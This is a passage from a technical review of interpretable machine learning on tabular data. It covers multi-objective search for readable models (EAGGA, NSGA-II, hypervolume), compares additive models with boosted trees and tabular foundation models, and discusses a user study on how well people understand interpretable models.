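2. It scores each candidate by cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the remaining fifth, five times over. The score is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The algorithm reads NF and NI from the finished trees and removes any permission that the trees didn't use from the grouping.
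3. It picks parents by repeatedly drawing two candidates at random and keeping the better one.
4. It combines pairs of parents. A child mixes their XGBoost settings and inserts some groups from one parent into the grouping of the other. If one parent has features 1, 2 and 3 in a group and receives a group that contains only feature 3, the old group keeps 1 and 2. Random mutations then move some features to other groups and change some settings.
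5. It adds ten children to the population, keeps the best 100 of the 110, and returns to step 3.

EAGGA has four objectives, so it needs a rule for which candidates count as better. It uses the rule from NSGA-II, a widely used evolutionary algorithm from 2002. NSGA-II finds the Pareto front of the population, sets it aside, finds the front of what remains, and so on. Candidates on earlier fronts rank higher. Within a front, candidates with more distant neighbours rank higher, which keeps the population spread out.

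If NSGA-II had to keep four of the hospital's six models, it would first drop D, the only one not on the front. It would then drop B, because B's neighbours on the front, A and C, are closer together than any other model's neighbours. NSGA-II doesn't use weights, so if it had room for five models it could keep B, which the weighted-sum method can never select.

### Scoring a front by its hypervolume

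The usual score for a whole front is its hypervolume. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) defines this as the size of the region that a set of points dominates, up to a fixed reference point. With two objectives, each model covers the rectangle between its position and the reference point, and the hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together.

For the hospital's models, take 20 features and 50% error as the reference point. Between 2 and 4 features the lowest available error is A's 30%, which is 20 points better than the reference. The other strips work in the same way:

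| Features | Lowest error | Points below 50% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 30% (A) | 20 | 2 × 20 = 40 |
| 4 to 5 | 27% (B) | 23 | 1 × 23 = 23 |
| 5 to 12 | 22% (C) | 28 | 7 × 28 = 196 |
| 12 to 20 | 18% (E) | 32 | 8 × 32 = 256 |

The total is 515 out of a possible 1,000, which only a model with no features and no errors could reach. D adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside C's. F also adds nothing, although it is on the front and has the lowest error. It uses 20 features, the same number as the reference point, so its rectangle has no width. If the reference point were at 21 features, F would add 1 to the total.

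According to Guerreiro and colleagues, the main reason to use hypervolume is that if one set of models dominates another, it always has the larger hypervolume. F shows that this holds only if the points lie strictly inside the reference point. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) therefore sets the reference point beyond the worst values on the front by a tenth of the range on each axis. For the hospital, that means 21.8 features and 31.3% error.

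The choice of reference point strongly affects which models matter. With the original point, removing A would reduce the area by 40 units, more than removing any other model. With the new one, removing A would reduce it by only 2.6, while removing C would still reduce it by 35 and removing E by 32. *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2020) states that, in general, a distant reference point favours the ends of a front and a close one favours the middle.

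Scaling can matter too, though the literature seems to disagree about it. Guerreiro and colleagues write that rescaling the objectives doesn't change how hypervolume ranks sets of points, while *Parallel Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Uniform Normalization and Bounded Objectives* (2023) calls the measure extremely sensitive to poor scaling. Multiplying an axis by a constant doesn't change the ranking, since it multiplies every area by the same amount, but taking a logarithm can. With the number of features on the axis, C alone has a hypervolume of 420 and A alone has 360. If we replace the number of features with its base-10 logarithm, C has about 17 and A has 20, so A ranks higher.

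### What EAGGA found

Schneider and colleagues tested EAGGA on twenty yes-or-no prediction tasks from public collections, with 522 to 96,320 cases and 4 to 970 features. They compared it with four baselines: ordinary XGBoost, a random forest, the Elastic-Net (a linear model with a penalty that sets some weights to zero), and the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). The EBM is a GAM that learns its curves by boosting and can add a chosen number of pairwise terms. They tuned all the baselines except the random forest for AUC alone, then treated the four resulting models as a front to compare with EAGGA's. Every method had eight hours on one processor. In some runs, mostly on nine of the tasks, this was too short to tune the EBM, so they used its default settings.

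EAGGA had the larger average hypervolume on all twenty tasks. But the reference point had an AUC of 0 and a value of 1 for NF, NI and NNM, which put most of the baselines in the same position as model F. The EBM cycles through every feature, so its NF is always 1 and it adds no hypervolume, however accurate it is. The same is true of a random forest or an XGBoost model that uses every feature.

One task, predicting days with high ozone from 72 weather measurements, shows the effect. The table gives the four baselines and 4 of the 16 models on EAGGA's front:

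| Model | Test AUC | Features used | Interacting pairs | Non-monotone features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGGA, fewest features | 0.802 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| EAGGA | 0.878 | 5 | 0% | 1 |
| EAGGA | 0.895 | 32 | 0% | 25 |
| EAGGA, most accurate | 0.906 | 31 | 15% | 31 |
| Elastic-Net | 0.894 | 57 | 0% | 0 |
| EBM | 0.902 | 72 | 1% | 72 |
| Random forest | 0.839 | 72 | 100% | 72 |
| XGBoost | 0.915 | 72 | 100% | 72 |

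The hypervolumes for both EAGGA and the baselines also include a model that uses no features, which has an AUC of 0.5 and a hypervolume of 0.5. On this task, only the Elastic-Net adds to the baselines' total, raising it to 0.58. EAGGA's five-feature model alone would reach 0.85. Yet EAGGA's front dominates only one of the four baselines, the random forest. The EBM has fewer interactions than any EAGGA model of similar accuracy, the Elastic-Net has no non-monotone features, and XGBoost has the highest AUC.

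EAGGA dominated the random forest in 81% of runs, the EBM in 46%, XGBoost in 40% and the Elastic-Net in 30%. These shares are more informative than hypervolume. When XGBoost uses every feature and every pair, any simpler model with at least the same AUC dominates it. The 40% therefore means, roughly, that EAGGA at least matched the AUC of tuned XGBoost in those runs and fell short in the rest, often by very little. On a task with 308 features, EAGGA's most accurate models had an average AUC of 0.860 and used 29% of the features and 11% of the pairs, while XGBoost used all of them for an AUC of 0.864. On such data the front is nearly flat at the complex end, as Rudin would expect.

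EAGGA's results seem to depend more on a good description of the search space and a good starting point than on evolutionary breeding. Schneider and colleagues also ran a standard multi-objective optimizer on XGBoost's ordinary settings, without the groups. It had a larger hypervolume than EAGGA only on tasks with few features. They also replaced the breeding with random search but kept the screening tests that build the first population. During the search, EAGGA's hypervolume was higher on 19 of the 20 tasks, but only by 0.008 on average. On the remaining task, which had 259 features, random search reached 0.919 and EAGGA 0.918, while EAGGA without the screening tests reached 0.807.

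### Choosing on one split, reporting on another

A search that compares thousands of models will favour those whose measured error is low by chance. Suppose the hospital tries 20 models with five features each, all with a true error of 22%, and tests each on 500 patients. The standard error of each measurement is about 1.9 percentage points. If the models' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would appear to have an error of about 18.5%, nearly as low as that of E, which uses 12 features. In practice the models would make many of the same mistakes, so the underestimate would be smaller, but it would remain. It also distorts the shape of the front, because it is largest at the sizes where the search tried the most models.

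The remedy is to choose the front on one part of the data and measure it on another. Schneider and colleagues ran each search on two thirds of the data and scored the chosen models on the remaining third. On the ozone task, 3 of EAGGA's 16 chosen models were no longer on the front when scored this way, because each had a lower AUC than another of the 16 and was no better on any other measure. One of the 3 had an AUC of 0.887 with 40 features, while another model had 0.895 with 32.

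Deleting models that turn out to be dominated on the test data would be a mistake, because a user who chose before seeing the test results could have picked one of them. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, propose reporting two fronts. The optimistic front keeps the chosen models that no other chosen model dominates on the test data. The pessimistic front keeps those that dominate no other chosen model, which are the worst a user could end up with. A larger difference between the two fronts' hypervolumes means the user's choice is less reliable.

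They tried this on a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, tuning two kinds of classifier for precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) and recall (the share of positive cases that get flagged). The same problem arises when one objective is interpretability. Each column below shows the hypervolume after a different number of random trials:

| Classifier and front | 50 trials | 200 trials | 500 trials |
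|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, validation | 0.566 | 0.643 | 0.656 |
| Random forest, optimistic | 0.583 | 0.627 | 0.638 |
| Random forest, pessimistic | 0.565 | 0.606 | 0.572 |
| Linear model, validation | 0.580 | 0.633 | 0.634 |
| Linear model, optimistic | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.592 |
| Linear model, pessimistic | 0.597 | 0.586 | 0.564 |

For the linear model, ten times as much searching improved the front on the validation data used for selection but made both test fronts worse. This result comes from one split of one small dataset, which Feurer and colleagues picked because results on it vary a lot.

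EAGGA's published hypervolumes are optimistic because dominated models add no area. EAGGA could also supply dozens of models per run from which to select the front on the test data, while the baselines supplied four. This gives EAGGA some advantage, but far too little to explain a difference like the one on the ozone task.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) is a larger analysis of a simpler case, tuning for accuracy alone. It re-examined tuning runs from several large published studies, excluding runs where tuning could improve almost nothing. In about 60% of the remaining runs, the final settings did at least as well on test data as any settings that had led earlier in the run. In about 10%, they did worse than the default settings or the first settings tried.

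A front also depends on how the data are split, so it needs error bars. Averaging the hypervolume over several splits, as in the EAGGA experiments, shows how much the total varies but not which parts of the front vary. To find out, an analyst can set a series of caps on the number of features, such as 2, 5, 10 and 20. On each split, the analyst uses validation data to pick the best model under each cap and records its test error. Plotting the median and range of these errors at each cap shows which parts of the front are stable.

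In *Genetic Generalized Additive Models*, Shankar and Cohen (2026) used NSGA-II to search for GAMs that predict Californian house prices from eight features. They give results for five random seeds, which is enough to show the variation. The lowest-error model on each front had a typical test error of between $62,000 and $68,000 and a complexity score of between 0.22 and 0.40. An ordinary GAM with flexible curves for all eight features had errors of between $65,000 and $72,000. The ranges overlap, but the evolved model was more accurate for every seed, by between $200 and $4,000. Comparisons between fronts should therefore use the same splits for both and look at the difference on each split. The compromise model that Shankar and Cohen picked from the middle of each front was more accurate than the ordinary GAM for only two of the five seeds.

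Their complexity score is a weaker proxy for interpretability than EAGGA's measures. It gives 30% of the weight to the share of features in use and 70% to the average width of the curves' confidence intervals. Collecting more data would narrow the intervals and so improve the score, even if the curves were no easier to read.

### Other searches since 2023

Researchers have since applied evolutionary search to other kinds of readable model. *PISA* (2025) builds models of patient survival from short formulas and returns several sets of them with different trade-offs between complexity and accuracy. *Exploring Multi-objective Approaches for Rule Generation in Rule-based Machine Learning* (Von Proeck, Wurth and colleagues, 2026) uses NSGA-II to find rules that each apply a linear formula to one region of the data. When the objectives were low error and wide coverage, many of the rules on the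 front were broad and inaccurate, because no other rule dominates the broadest one. Few of them passed the later step that selects rules for the final model. The best second objective was novelty, which rewards a rule for covering different cases from its neighbours.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) describes a method that caps the number of parts in an explanation and trains one model within that cap. This amounts to computing a single point by the constraint method instead of a whole front, which may be enough for a user with a fixed limit. On 40 datasets, the method's average AUC was within 1.4 points of that of tuned boosted trees, with roughly 14 to 28 times fewer parts. Sixteen of the datasets were synthetic tests of feature interactions, which the method is designed to find, and the EBM still had a slightly higher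 AUC overall.

### Readable substitutes for a fixed black box

*Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* searches for small decision trees that imitate an existing black box. In most of its experiments the black box is a small neural network, and the trees may contain at most five internal nodes, each of which tests one feature. The two objectives are the tree's fidelity to the black box on a sample of inputs and an explainability score, which is higher for smaller trees and, if the user wishes, for trees that use preferred features. When all features have the same weight, as in three of the paper's four main examples, the score is 20 minus the number of internal nodes.

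EAGGA can't prove that it has found the best models, but this method offers a limited proof. After a tree search proposes candidates, the program checks each one to see whether any allowed tree dominates it while being better by no more than a set margin on either objective. It writes this condition as a logical formula and passes it to a SAT solver, which determines whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies the formula. A satisfying assignment describes a better tree, which replaces the candidate, and the program repeats the check. If no such assignment exists, the candidate is locally Pareto-optimal.

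The guarantee rules out trees that are slightly better but not trees that are much better, because those lie outside the margin. In the main examples, the margin for agreement was ten sampled inputs, so a tree that agreed with the black box on eleven more could still exist. The margin for explainability was five points. When the features have equal weights, this covers every possible tree size, so only the agreement margin limits the check.

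In exchange, the method handles larger problems. An earlier tool that guarantees global optimality finished within 20 minutes on two of the four main examples. On those two, the tree search alone found 8 of the 12 globally optimal points. On the other two, the earlier tool returned nothing, while the new method returned at least four trees for each and proved two of them locally optimal.

In an example about an aircraft's camera system, the solver improved one tree's agreement from 91.6% to 91.8% at the same explainability score. With about 435 samples, this means the tree agreed on one more input. The proof covers only those samples, and the standard error of the agreement rate on new inputs would be about 1.3 points.

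The paper calls its fidelity axis "correctness", but its front can't be compared directly with one that measures accuracy against true labels. Suppose a black box is right in 85% of yes-or-no cases, and two substitutes of the same size agree with it in 95% and 90% of cases. The first dominates on a fidelity front. But if the first differs from the black box only where the black box is right, its accuracy is 80%. If the second differs only where the black box is wrong, its accuracy is 95%, and it dominates on a front that uses true labels. An auditor who wants to know how a deployed system behaves should use fidelity, because a substitute that corrects the system's mistakes would hide them. A hospital choosing a model to use on patients should measure error against what happened to the patients.

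## Additive models against the strongest tabular black boxes

Among readable models for tabular data, generalized additive models (GAMs) often come closest to black boxes in accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. The two that led on regression tasks were the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which is a GAM, and symbolic regression, which searches for formulas. Comparing GAMs with black boxes is therefore a good test of how much accuracy a reader has to give up for a readable model, as long as the GAM's curves stay readable and the black box is a strong one.

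### How an additive model predicts

A GAM has the form

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve that turns the value of one feature into a score. The link function g puts the outcome on a scale where adding scores makes sense. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, it is usually the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose a hospital uses a GAM with three features to predict which patients will need intensive care:

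| Part of the model | Patient's value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −2.0 |
| Age | 78 | +0.9 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 95 | +0.7 |
| Temperature | 36.8 °C | −0.1 |
| Total | | −0.5 |

The predicted probability is 1/(1 + e^0.5), or 38%. A doctor can see that this patient's low blood pressure adds 0.7 to the log-odds, which doubles the odds, and can check on the full curve that the score falls as the pressure returns to normal. The curve is easy to read because it is the same for every patient, but this also means the model can't represent low blood pressure raising the log-odds more in old patients than in young ones.

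Many modern GAMs therefore add terms that depend on two features at once, which can be shown as heatmaps. Researchers call these models GA²Ms. If a term for age and blood pressure adds another 0.5 for this patient, the total is 0 and the probability rises to 50%.

The older method learns the curves with splines, which are smooth functions made of short polynomial pieces, and penalizes wiggliness. The EBM uses small decision trees instead. InterpretML's documentation page, *Explainable Boosting Machine*, describes training that takes the features in turn. The program fits a small tree to the model's remaining errors using only the first feature, adds a small fraction of that tree to the first feature's curve, moves on to the second feature, and repeats the cycle many times. Because each tree uses one feature, all the trees for age add up to a single curve for age. The steps are so small that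 the order of the features doesn't matter.

*Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* was the first large comparison of ways to learn GAMs. Boosting with shallow trees, where each step averages trees fit to resampled copies of the data, did best on datasets with few or moderately many features. Other researchers have replaced the trees with one small neural network per feature. GAMformer, described in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), uses a pretrained network to estimate every feature's curve in one pass.

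Choosing the pairs is harder, because 20 features form 190 of them. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes FAST, the EBM's usual screening method, as a greedy heuristic. Such methods look for pairs that would reduce the model's remaining errors, and can miss effects that involve three or more features.

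### When there is too much to read

Pair terms make a GAM harder to read because they add plots and spread each feature's effect across several of them. In a model with eight features and all 28 possible pairs, someone who wants to know how blood pressure affects the prediction has to combine one curve with seven heatmaps. The individual heatmaps can be hard to read too. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, observes that heatmaps from the EBM and similar models often have irregular contours and sharp local jumps, which a practitioner can't check against what is known about the subject.

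A GAM without pairs can also become too large. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) tested additive models on two datasets with 4,296 and 5,000 features. Versions limited to 500 features were the most accurate GAMs on these datasets, while versions limited to 50 did worse than other GAMs. A person can read any one of 500 curves but would struggle to keep them all in mind.

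Even a GAM with only a few curves may be one of several that fit. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that many GAM configurations predict about equally well but look different when plotted. Two analysts could show a doctor a smooth curve and a jagged one for the same feature, both from models that are about equally accurate.

### Seven additive models and seven common ones

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024), the best-known recent comparison, tested seven GAMs and seven other models on twenty tabular datasets. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten of the datasets were yes-or-no tasks and ten were regressions. Of the seven other models, two were interpretable (a linear or logistic regression and a decision tree) and five were black boxes: a random forest, two boosted-tree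 programs (XGBoost and CatBoost), an ordinary neural network, and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables.

Kruschel and colleagues tuned the models extensively and used cross-validation, which took 68,500 training runs, an average of about 245 for each model on each dataset. Such extensive tuning guards against the kind of lopsided comparison Rudin objected to.

They judged interpretability by examining the models' visual output. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, they used six criteria: whether the model is additive, how few terms it has, how close its curves are to straight lines, how smooth the curves are, whether each curve only rises or only falls, and whether a person can plot them. These overlap with the obstacles Räz identified, and they include smoothness, which EAGGA did not measure. But the study did not measure interpretability numerically, so it can't show how much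 accuracy each additional curve or heatmap adds.

Dimitriadis and colleagues describe the GAMs' accuracy as competitive with that of the black boxes, and Kruschel and colleagues conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data. The second claim is weaker than it may sound, because a strict trade-off would mean that a more interpretable model always predicts worse, and a few datasets on which a GAM matches the best black box are enough to refute that. The best black box could still be slightly ahead on most datasets. It also matters whether one of the seven GAMs does well on every dataset or a different one wins each time, because a hospital has to choose a model before it sees the test results.

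### The black box has changed

Kruschel and colleagues posted their study in September 2024, and the journal version appeared in 2026. Between those dates, a new kind of model, the tabular foundation model, overtook the black boxes they had used. It is a neural network that its developers train once, usually on millions of artificial tables. A hospital can then give it the records of past patients with their outcomes, along with the records of new patients, and the network predicts the new outcomes in one pass, without any training on the hospital's table. It is a black box in a strong sense, because each prediction depends on the past patients' records through many layers of computation.

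The usual test is TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets chosen from more than a thousand candidates. It ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess based on how often one competitor beats another. A 200-point lead means an expected win rate of about 76%, and a 300-point lead means about 85%.

Prior Labs' technical report *TabPFN-3* (May 2026) ranks the company's new model ahead of all other single models on TabArena. TabPFN-3 beat the boosted-tree programs XGBoost, CatBoost and LightGBM in more than 80% of comparisons, even though the benchmark tuned each program and combined several versions of it. A variant that computes for longer before answering won more than 93% of the time. It led the best model from outside the TabPFN family by over 200 Elo points on the whole benchmark and by over 420 on the 15 largest datasets, which have between 10,000 and 100,000 rows.

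TabPFN-3 was soon overtaken. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) gives the standings of 19 October, when the largest Kumo model ranked first of 97 single-model entries with 1,962 points, on a scale that sets a random forest at 1,000. LimiX-2, another foundation model, had 1,952, which is well within the margin of error. Kumo won 74% of its comparisons with TabPFN-3.5, the successor to TabPFN-3. The best tuned and ensembled trees and conventional neural networks were more than 300 points behind even the smallest Kumo model.

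Both reports also plot Pareto fronts, but with running time as the second objective instead of interpretability. Neither discusses how additive models rank. Elo would also be a poor accuracy axis for an interpretability front, because it doesn't account for the size of each win. A model with an AUC of 0.901 on every dataset would win every comparison with a model at 0.900, even though the difference would barely matter to a hospital.

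A more accurate black box can't remove a GAM from the Pareto front, because it is less interpretable and so can't dominate the GAM. It does extend the front to a lower error, which increases the measured accuracy lost by choosing the GAM. A study whose strongest black box is CatBoost therefore gives a lower bound on that loss where a foundation model is more accurate.

### New additive models

Several interpretable models from 2026 address unreadable curves and heatmaps. Koike's BAM replaces free-form heatmaps with simple hills and valleys. Each part of the model depends on at most two features and has a single peak or trough, described by eight numbers: its height, the two coordinates of its centre, its angle, and its width in four directions. In an example about survival on the Titanic, the model has three parts. For one passenger, who died, they contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097, which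 together with a constant of −0.010 give a survival probability of about 13%.

Koike compared a version of BAM with 15 parts with EBMs on six datasets. For the first three the table shows the root mean squared error, where lower is better, and for the others the AUC, where higher is better:

| Dataset | EBM without pairs | BAM, 15 parts | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californian house prices (error) | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 |
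| Bike rentals (error) | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| Wine quality (error) | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
| Titanic survival (AUC) | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| Income (AUC) | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

On the house prices, which have eight features, the EBM without pairs has eight curves and a lower error than BAM with 15 parts, so it dominates BAM if we count plots. It also dominates BAM on the wine data, with 11 curves. On the bike rentals, BAM has slightly more plots than the EBM without pairs but a third less error, so both are on the front. Counting numbers instead of plots could put BAM back on the front, because its 15 parts take about 120 numbers to write down, while a single EBM curve can have dozens of steps.

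*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) simplifies the curves themselves. For each numerical feature in a classification task, it keeps at most one low and one high cutoff beyond which the outcome is unusually common or rare, and gives each cutoff a weight. In data on liver disease, one rule flags bilirubin of at least 5.94 mg/dL. Of the 62 patients at or above that level, 58% had the most advanced stage, compared with 35% of all patients.

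Zhao and Welsch tested FlagGAM on six yes-or-no tasks, with 1,000 random splits of each dataset into training and test data. The table shows the average AUC:

| Dataset | FlagGAM | EBM without pairs | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.866 |
| Breast cancer | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.986 | 0.992 |
| Heart disease | 0.880 | 0.895 | 0.891 | 0.908 |
| German credit | 0.775 | 0.792 | 0.785 | 0.815 |
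| Income | 0.912 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.928 |
| Bank marketing | 0.801 | 0.807 | 0.811 | 0.821 |

XGBoost scores higher than the EBM on all six datasets, but by only 1.2 points of AUC on average, which means it correctly orders about 12 more of every 1,000 random pairs of a sick and a healthy patient. FlagGAM's simpler curves lower the AUC by about another 0.9 points. The random forest scores lower than the EBM on four datasets, so a study that used it as the only black box would have found no trade-off on most of these tasks.

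Jia and colleagues use a foundation model to improve a GAM. Their method, TabDistill, gives the data to an earlier version of TabPFN and runs a separate explanation program to find which features interact in each of TabPFN's predictions. It counts how often each combination of features appears and adds the most frequent ones to an EBM. In tests with one to eight added terms, these EBMs usually predicted better than EBMs with the pairs that FAST chose.

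They also ranked six models on a collection of small regression datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features. By average absolute error, TabPFN had a mean rank of 1.63, the EBM with four added terms 2.26, and XGBoost 3.30. The additive model therefore ranked, on average, ahead of a standard black box and behind a newer one. Ranks, like Elo scores, don't show how large the differences in error were. The added terms can involve three features, which a single heatmap can't display.

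Dimitriadis and colleagues built a spline model called CoGA2M and tested it on TALENT, a collection of 300 datasets. It finished in the top third of about 30 models, and they describe its performance as comparable to that of XGBoost and CatBoost. But it starts with terms for every pair of features and relies on a penalty to shrink the useless ones. A table with 50 features has 1,225 pairs, so CoGA2M's good rank is weak evidence about how well models that a person can read in full would perform.

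The system with the smallest published gap to a recent foundation model is only partly readable. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) fit one linear model to the whole dataset, then correct it for each new case using similar past cases. Across 386 evaluations, the system was 1.1 percentage points behind the foundation model TabICLv2, and it beat CatBoost in 266. A doctor could see how each feature contributed to a patient's score. But the foundation model determines which past cases count as similar, and the formula changes from patient to patient, so the doctor can't check the model as a whole before using it.

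### Comparing on equal terms

Many of these results come from studies that treated the competing models differently. Koike trained BAM ten times on each split and kept the version that fitted the training data best, while the decision tree, XGBoost and the EBM ran once with default settings. This favours BAM, so its losses to the EBM are more convincing than its wins. Giving models equal time does not always mean tuning them equally either. In the EAGGA experiments, for example, the EBMs were untuned. An equal budget is even harder to define for foundation models, which need no tuning on the new table but have already used thousands of hours of computing. Someone choosing a model for one hospital can reasonably ignore that earlier computing and tune every other model for as long as tuning helps.

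Ensembling, which means averaging the predictions of several models, usually improves accuracy, and the leading black boxes rely on it. TabPFN-3 averages eight versions of its prediction by default, and the largest Kumo model averages 16. Averaging decision trees produces a forest that nobody can read, but averaged GAMs stay readable. If a hospital trains eight GAMs without pairs and averages their scores on the log-odds scale, the result is another GAM, whose curve for age is the average of the eight age curves. A comparison that ensembles only the black box therefore understates the accuracy that a GAM can reach without adding curves. Pairs are an exception, because if eight models each choose four different pairs, their average has 32 heatmaps.

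A fair comparison also requires the same features and splits for every model. The "Income" rows in the two tables above both use the Adult dataset, but Koike used a version with 13,379 people and eight features. The EBM without pairs scored 0.928 on Koike's version and 0.921 on Zhao and Welsch's, a difference as large as XGBoost's lead over the EBM in Zhao and Welsch's tests. Comparing Koike's EBM with Zhao and Welsch's XGBoost would therefore hide that lead. Zhao and Welsch also removed call length from the bank marketing data, because a bank can't know it before making the call. If a foundation model gets doctors' free-text notes while the GAM gets only the numerical columns, the gap between them includes the value of the notes.

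How researchers split the data can also change the ranking. A random split puts similar cases in both the training and test sets, whereas a hospital may want a model that works on patients from a different hospital. Kumo came first on TabArena but fourth on another benchmark's grouped splits, where the test cases come from groups absent from the training data. LightGBM and two tuned and combined neural networks ranked above it.

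Additive models may have an advantage when new cases differ from old ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues held out a connected region from the middle of each of 40 regression datasets as the test set, using a program to search for regions where models would do badly. CoGA2M's accuracy fell by less than LightGBM's, and the difference was statistically significant. Zhao and Welsch found that FlagGAM's AUC fell least when they deleted values or added noise on three datasets. A smaller fall doesn't guarantee a better final score, but a front drawn on clean, random splits would not show this benefit.

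### Is Rudin right about tabular data?

For comparisons with the black boxes of the 2010s, the evidence mostly supports Rudin's claim that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on such data. In Zhao and Welsch's tests, the EBM without pairwise interactions scored 0.1 to 2.3 AUC points below XGBoost. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither GAMs nor neural networks consistently performed better. The networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more features, as we would expect from Dziugaite and colleagues' analysis.

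The bike rental dataset is a clear exception. Adding feature pairs halved the EBM's error there, from 99.8 to 49.4, so no set of separate curves would have been nearly as accurate. This result is consistent with Rudin's claim only if a GAM with heatmaps still counts as interpretable. That is reasonable for a handful of pairs, but Koike used the EBM's default setting, which allows up to five pairs per feature, or as many as 65 heatmaps for this dataset's 13 features.

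Foundation models weaken the claim further. TabPFN-3 beat tuned and ensembled trees in four out of five comparisons, whereas Rudin's argument from noise implies that many different models should be about equally good, so no single kind should win very often. Its margins might be small, which would leave the front nearly flat, as she expects, but the differences would still consistently favour the black box. A sharper test would give an EBM the same tuning and ensembling as the trees, cap its number of plots, and report the gap between its error and a current foundation model's on each dataset.

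## Measuring interpretability with people

Capping the number of plots in a GAM helps readers only if they understand a model better when it has fewer plots. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar assumption with users on two public policy problems and reported that people understood black boxes about as well as interpretable models. If that is true in general, a front that uses a proxy such as model size shows differences that users don't notice.

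### Four systems and two questions

The first problem was to predict which Portuguese secondary school students would fail their final year, so that schools could give extra tutoring to up to a quarter of them. The second was to predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect up to a quarter. Bell and colleagues tested four systems on each problem:

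- a decision tree, with its diagram
- a linear regression, with its formula
- a random forest, with no explanation
- the same random forest with SHAP, a program that estimates how much each feature pushed one particular prediction up or down

Every system also came with an overview that included how important each feature was to the model as a whole.

The participants were 168 Americans who worked in schools, for the student problem, and 168 who worked in property rental and leasing, for the house problem. Each person used one interpretable model and one version of the forest, in random order, and did two tasks with each. In the first task, they read a profile of a student or house and said what the model would predict. In the second, they saw a profile with the model's prediction and picked the feature that most influenced the model's predictions overall. They then rated eight statements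 about how well they understood the system and how confusing it was.

On the first task, the difference between black-box and interpretable models was not significant for either problem. The p value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were none in reality, was 0.296 for both. The table shows the share of people who succeeded at the second task, with 95% intervals calculated from the published answer counts. For the houses, it takes the right answer to be the house's grade, which most people chose:

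| System | Students | Houses |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78% (68 to 86) | 26% (18 to 37) |
| Linear regression | 94% (86 to 97) | 85% (75 to 91) |
| Random forest | 87% (77 to 93) | 63% (51 to 73) |
| Random forest with SHAP | 96% (89 to 98) | 85% (76 to 91) |

Bell and colleagues again found no significant difference between the two kinds of model, although the decision tree did significantly worse than linear regression and the forest with SHAP.

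On each problem, the best black box and the best interpretable model were also within one percentage point of each other in overall accuracy. A larger gap appeared only for the houses, on a measure chosen to suit the assessors. This was the percentage of houses that really were expensive among the quarter that a model ranked highest. XGBoost scored 85% and the decision tree 78%, so XGBoost would find seven more expensive houses in every hundred inspections. But no participant used XGBoost, and the random forest they did use scored 78%, the same as the tree.

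### No significant difference is not equality

A study can fail to find a difference because there is none or because it had too few participants. In the student survey, the test result for the first task implies that 20 people succeeded only with one kind of model and 13 only with the other. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 11. To show that two kinds of model are equally clear, researchers would have to choose a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and find that the whole interval lies within it. With 160 people answering one question per model, even identical scores would have been compatible with a true difference of up to about 7 points in either direction.

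Bell and colleagues' statement that all four measures showed no difference between interpretable models and black boxes is hard to accept. On the second task for the houses, 120 of 160 people picked the house's grade when they used a forest, and 91 of 160 did when they used an interpretable model. If grade was the right answer for every model, p would be below 0.01 however the answers were paired, but the paper reports 0.108. In the questionnaires, people found the interpretable models significantly more confusing on both problems and felt they understood them significantly less on the houses. Where the measures differed, the black boxes did better. Garouani and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as demonstrating that interpretable models have no inherent advantage in explainability.

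### What the tasks measured

People can often predict a model's output without knowing how the model works. A teacher who expects students with poor first-year grades to fail will usually predict the output of a model that has learned the same pattern. Asking people to predict outputs therefore partly measures how closely the model matches common sense, and a random forest could match it as closely as a decision tree.

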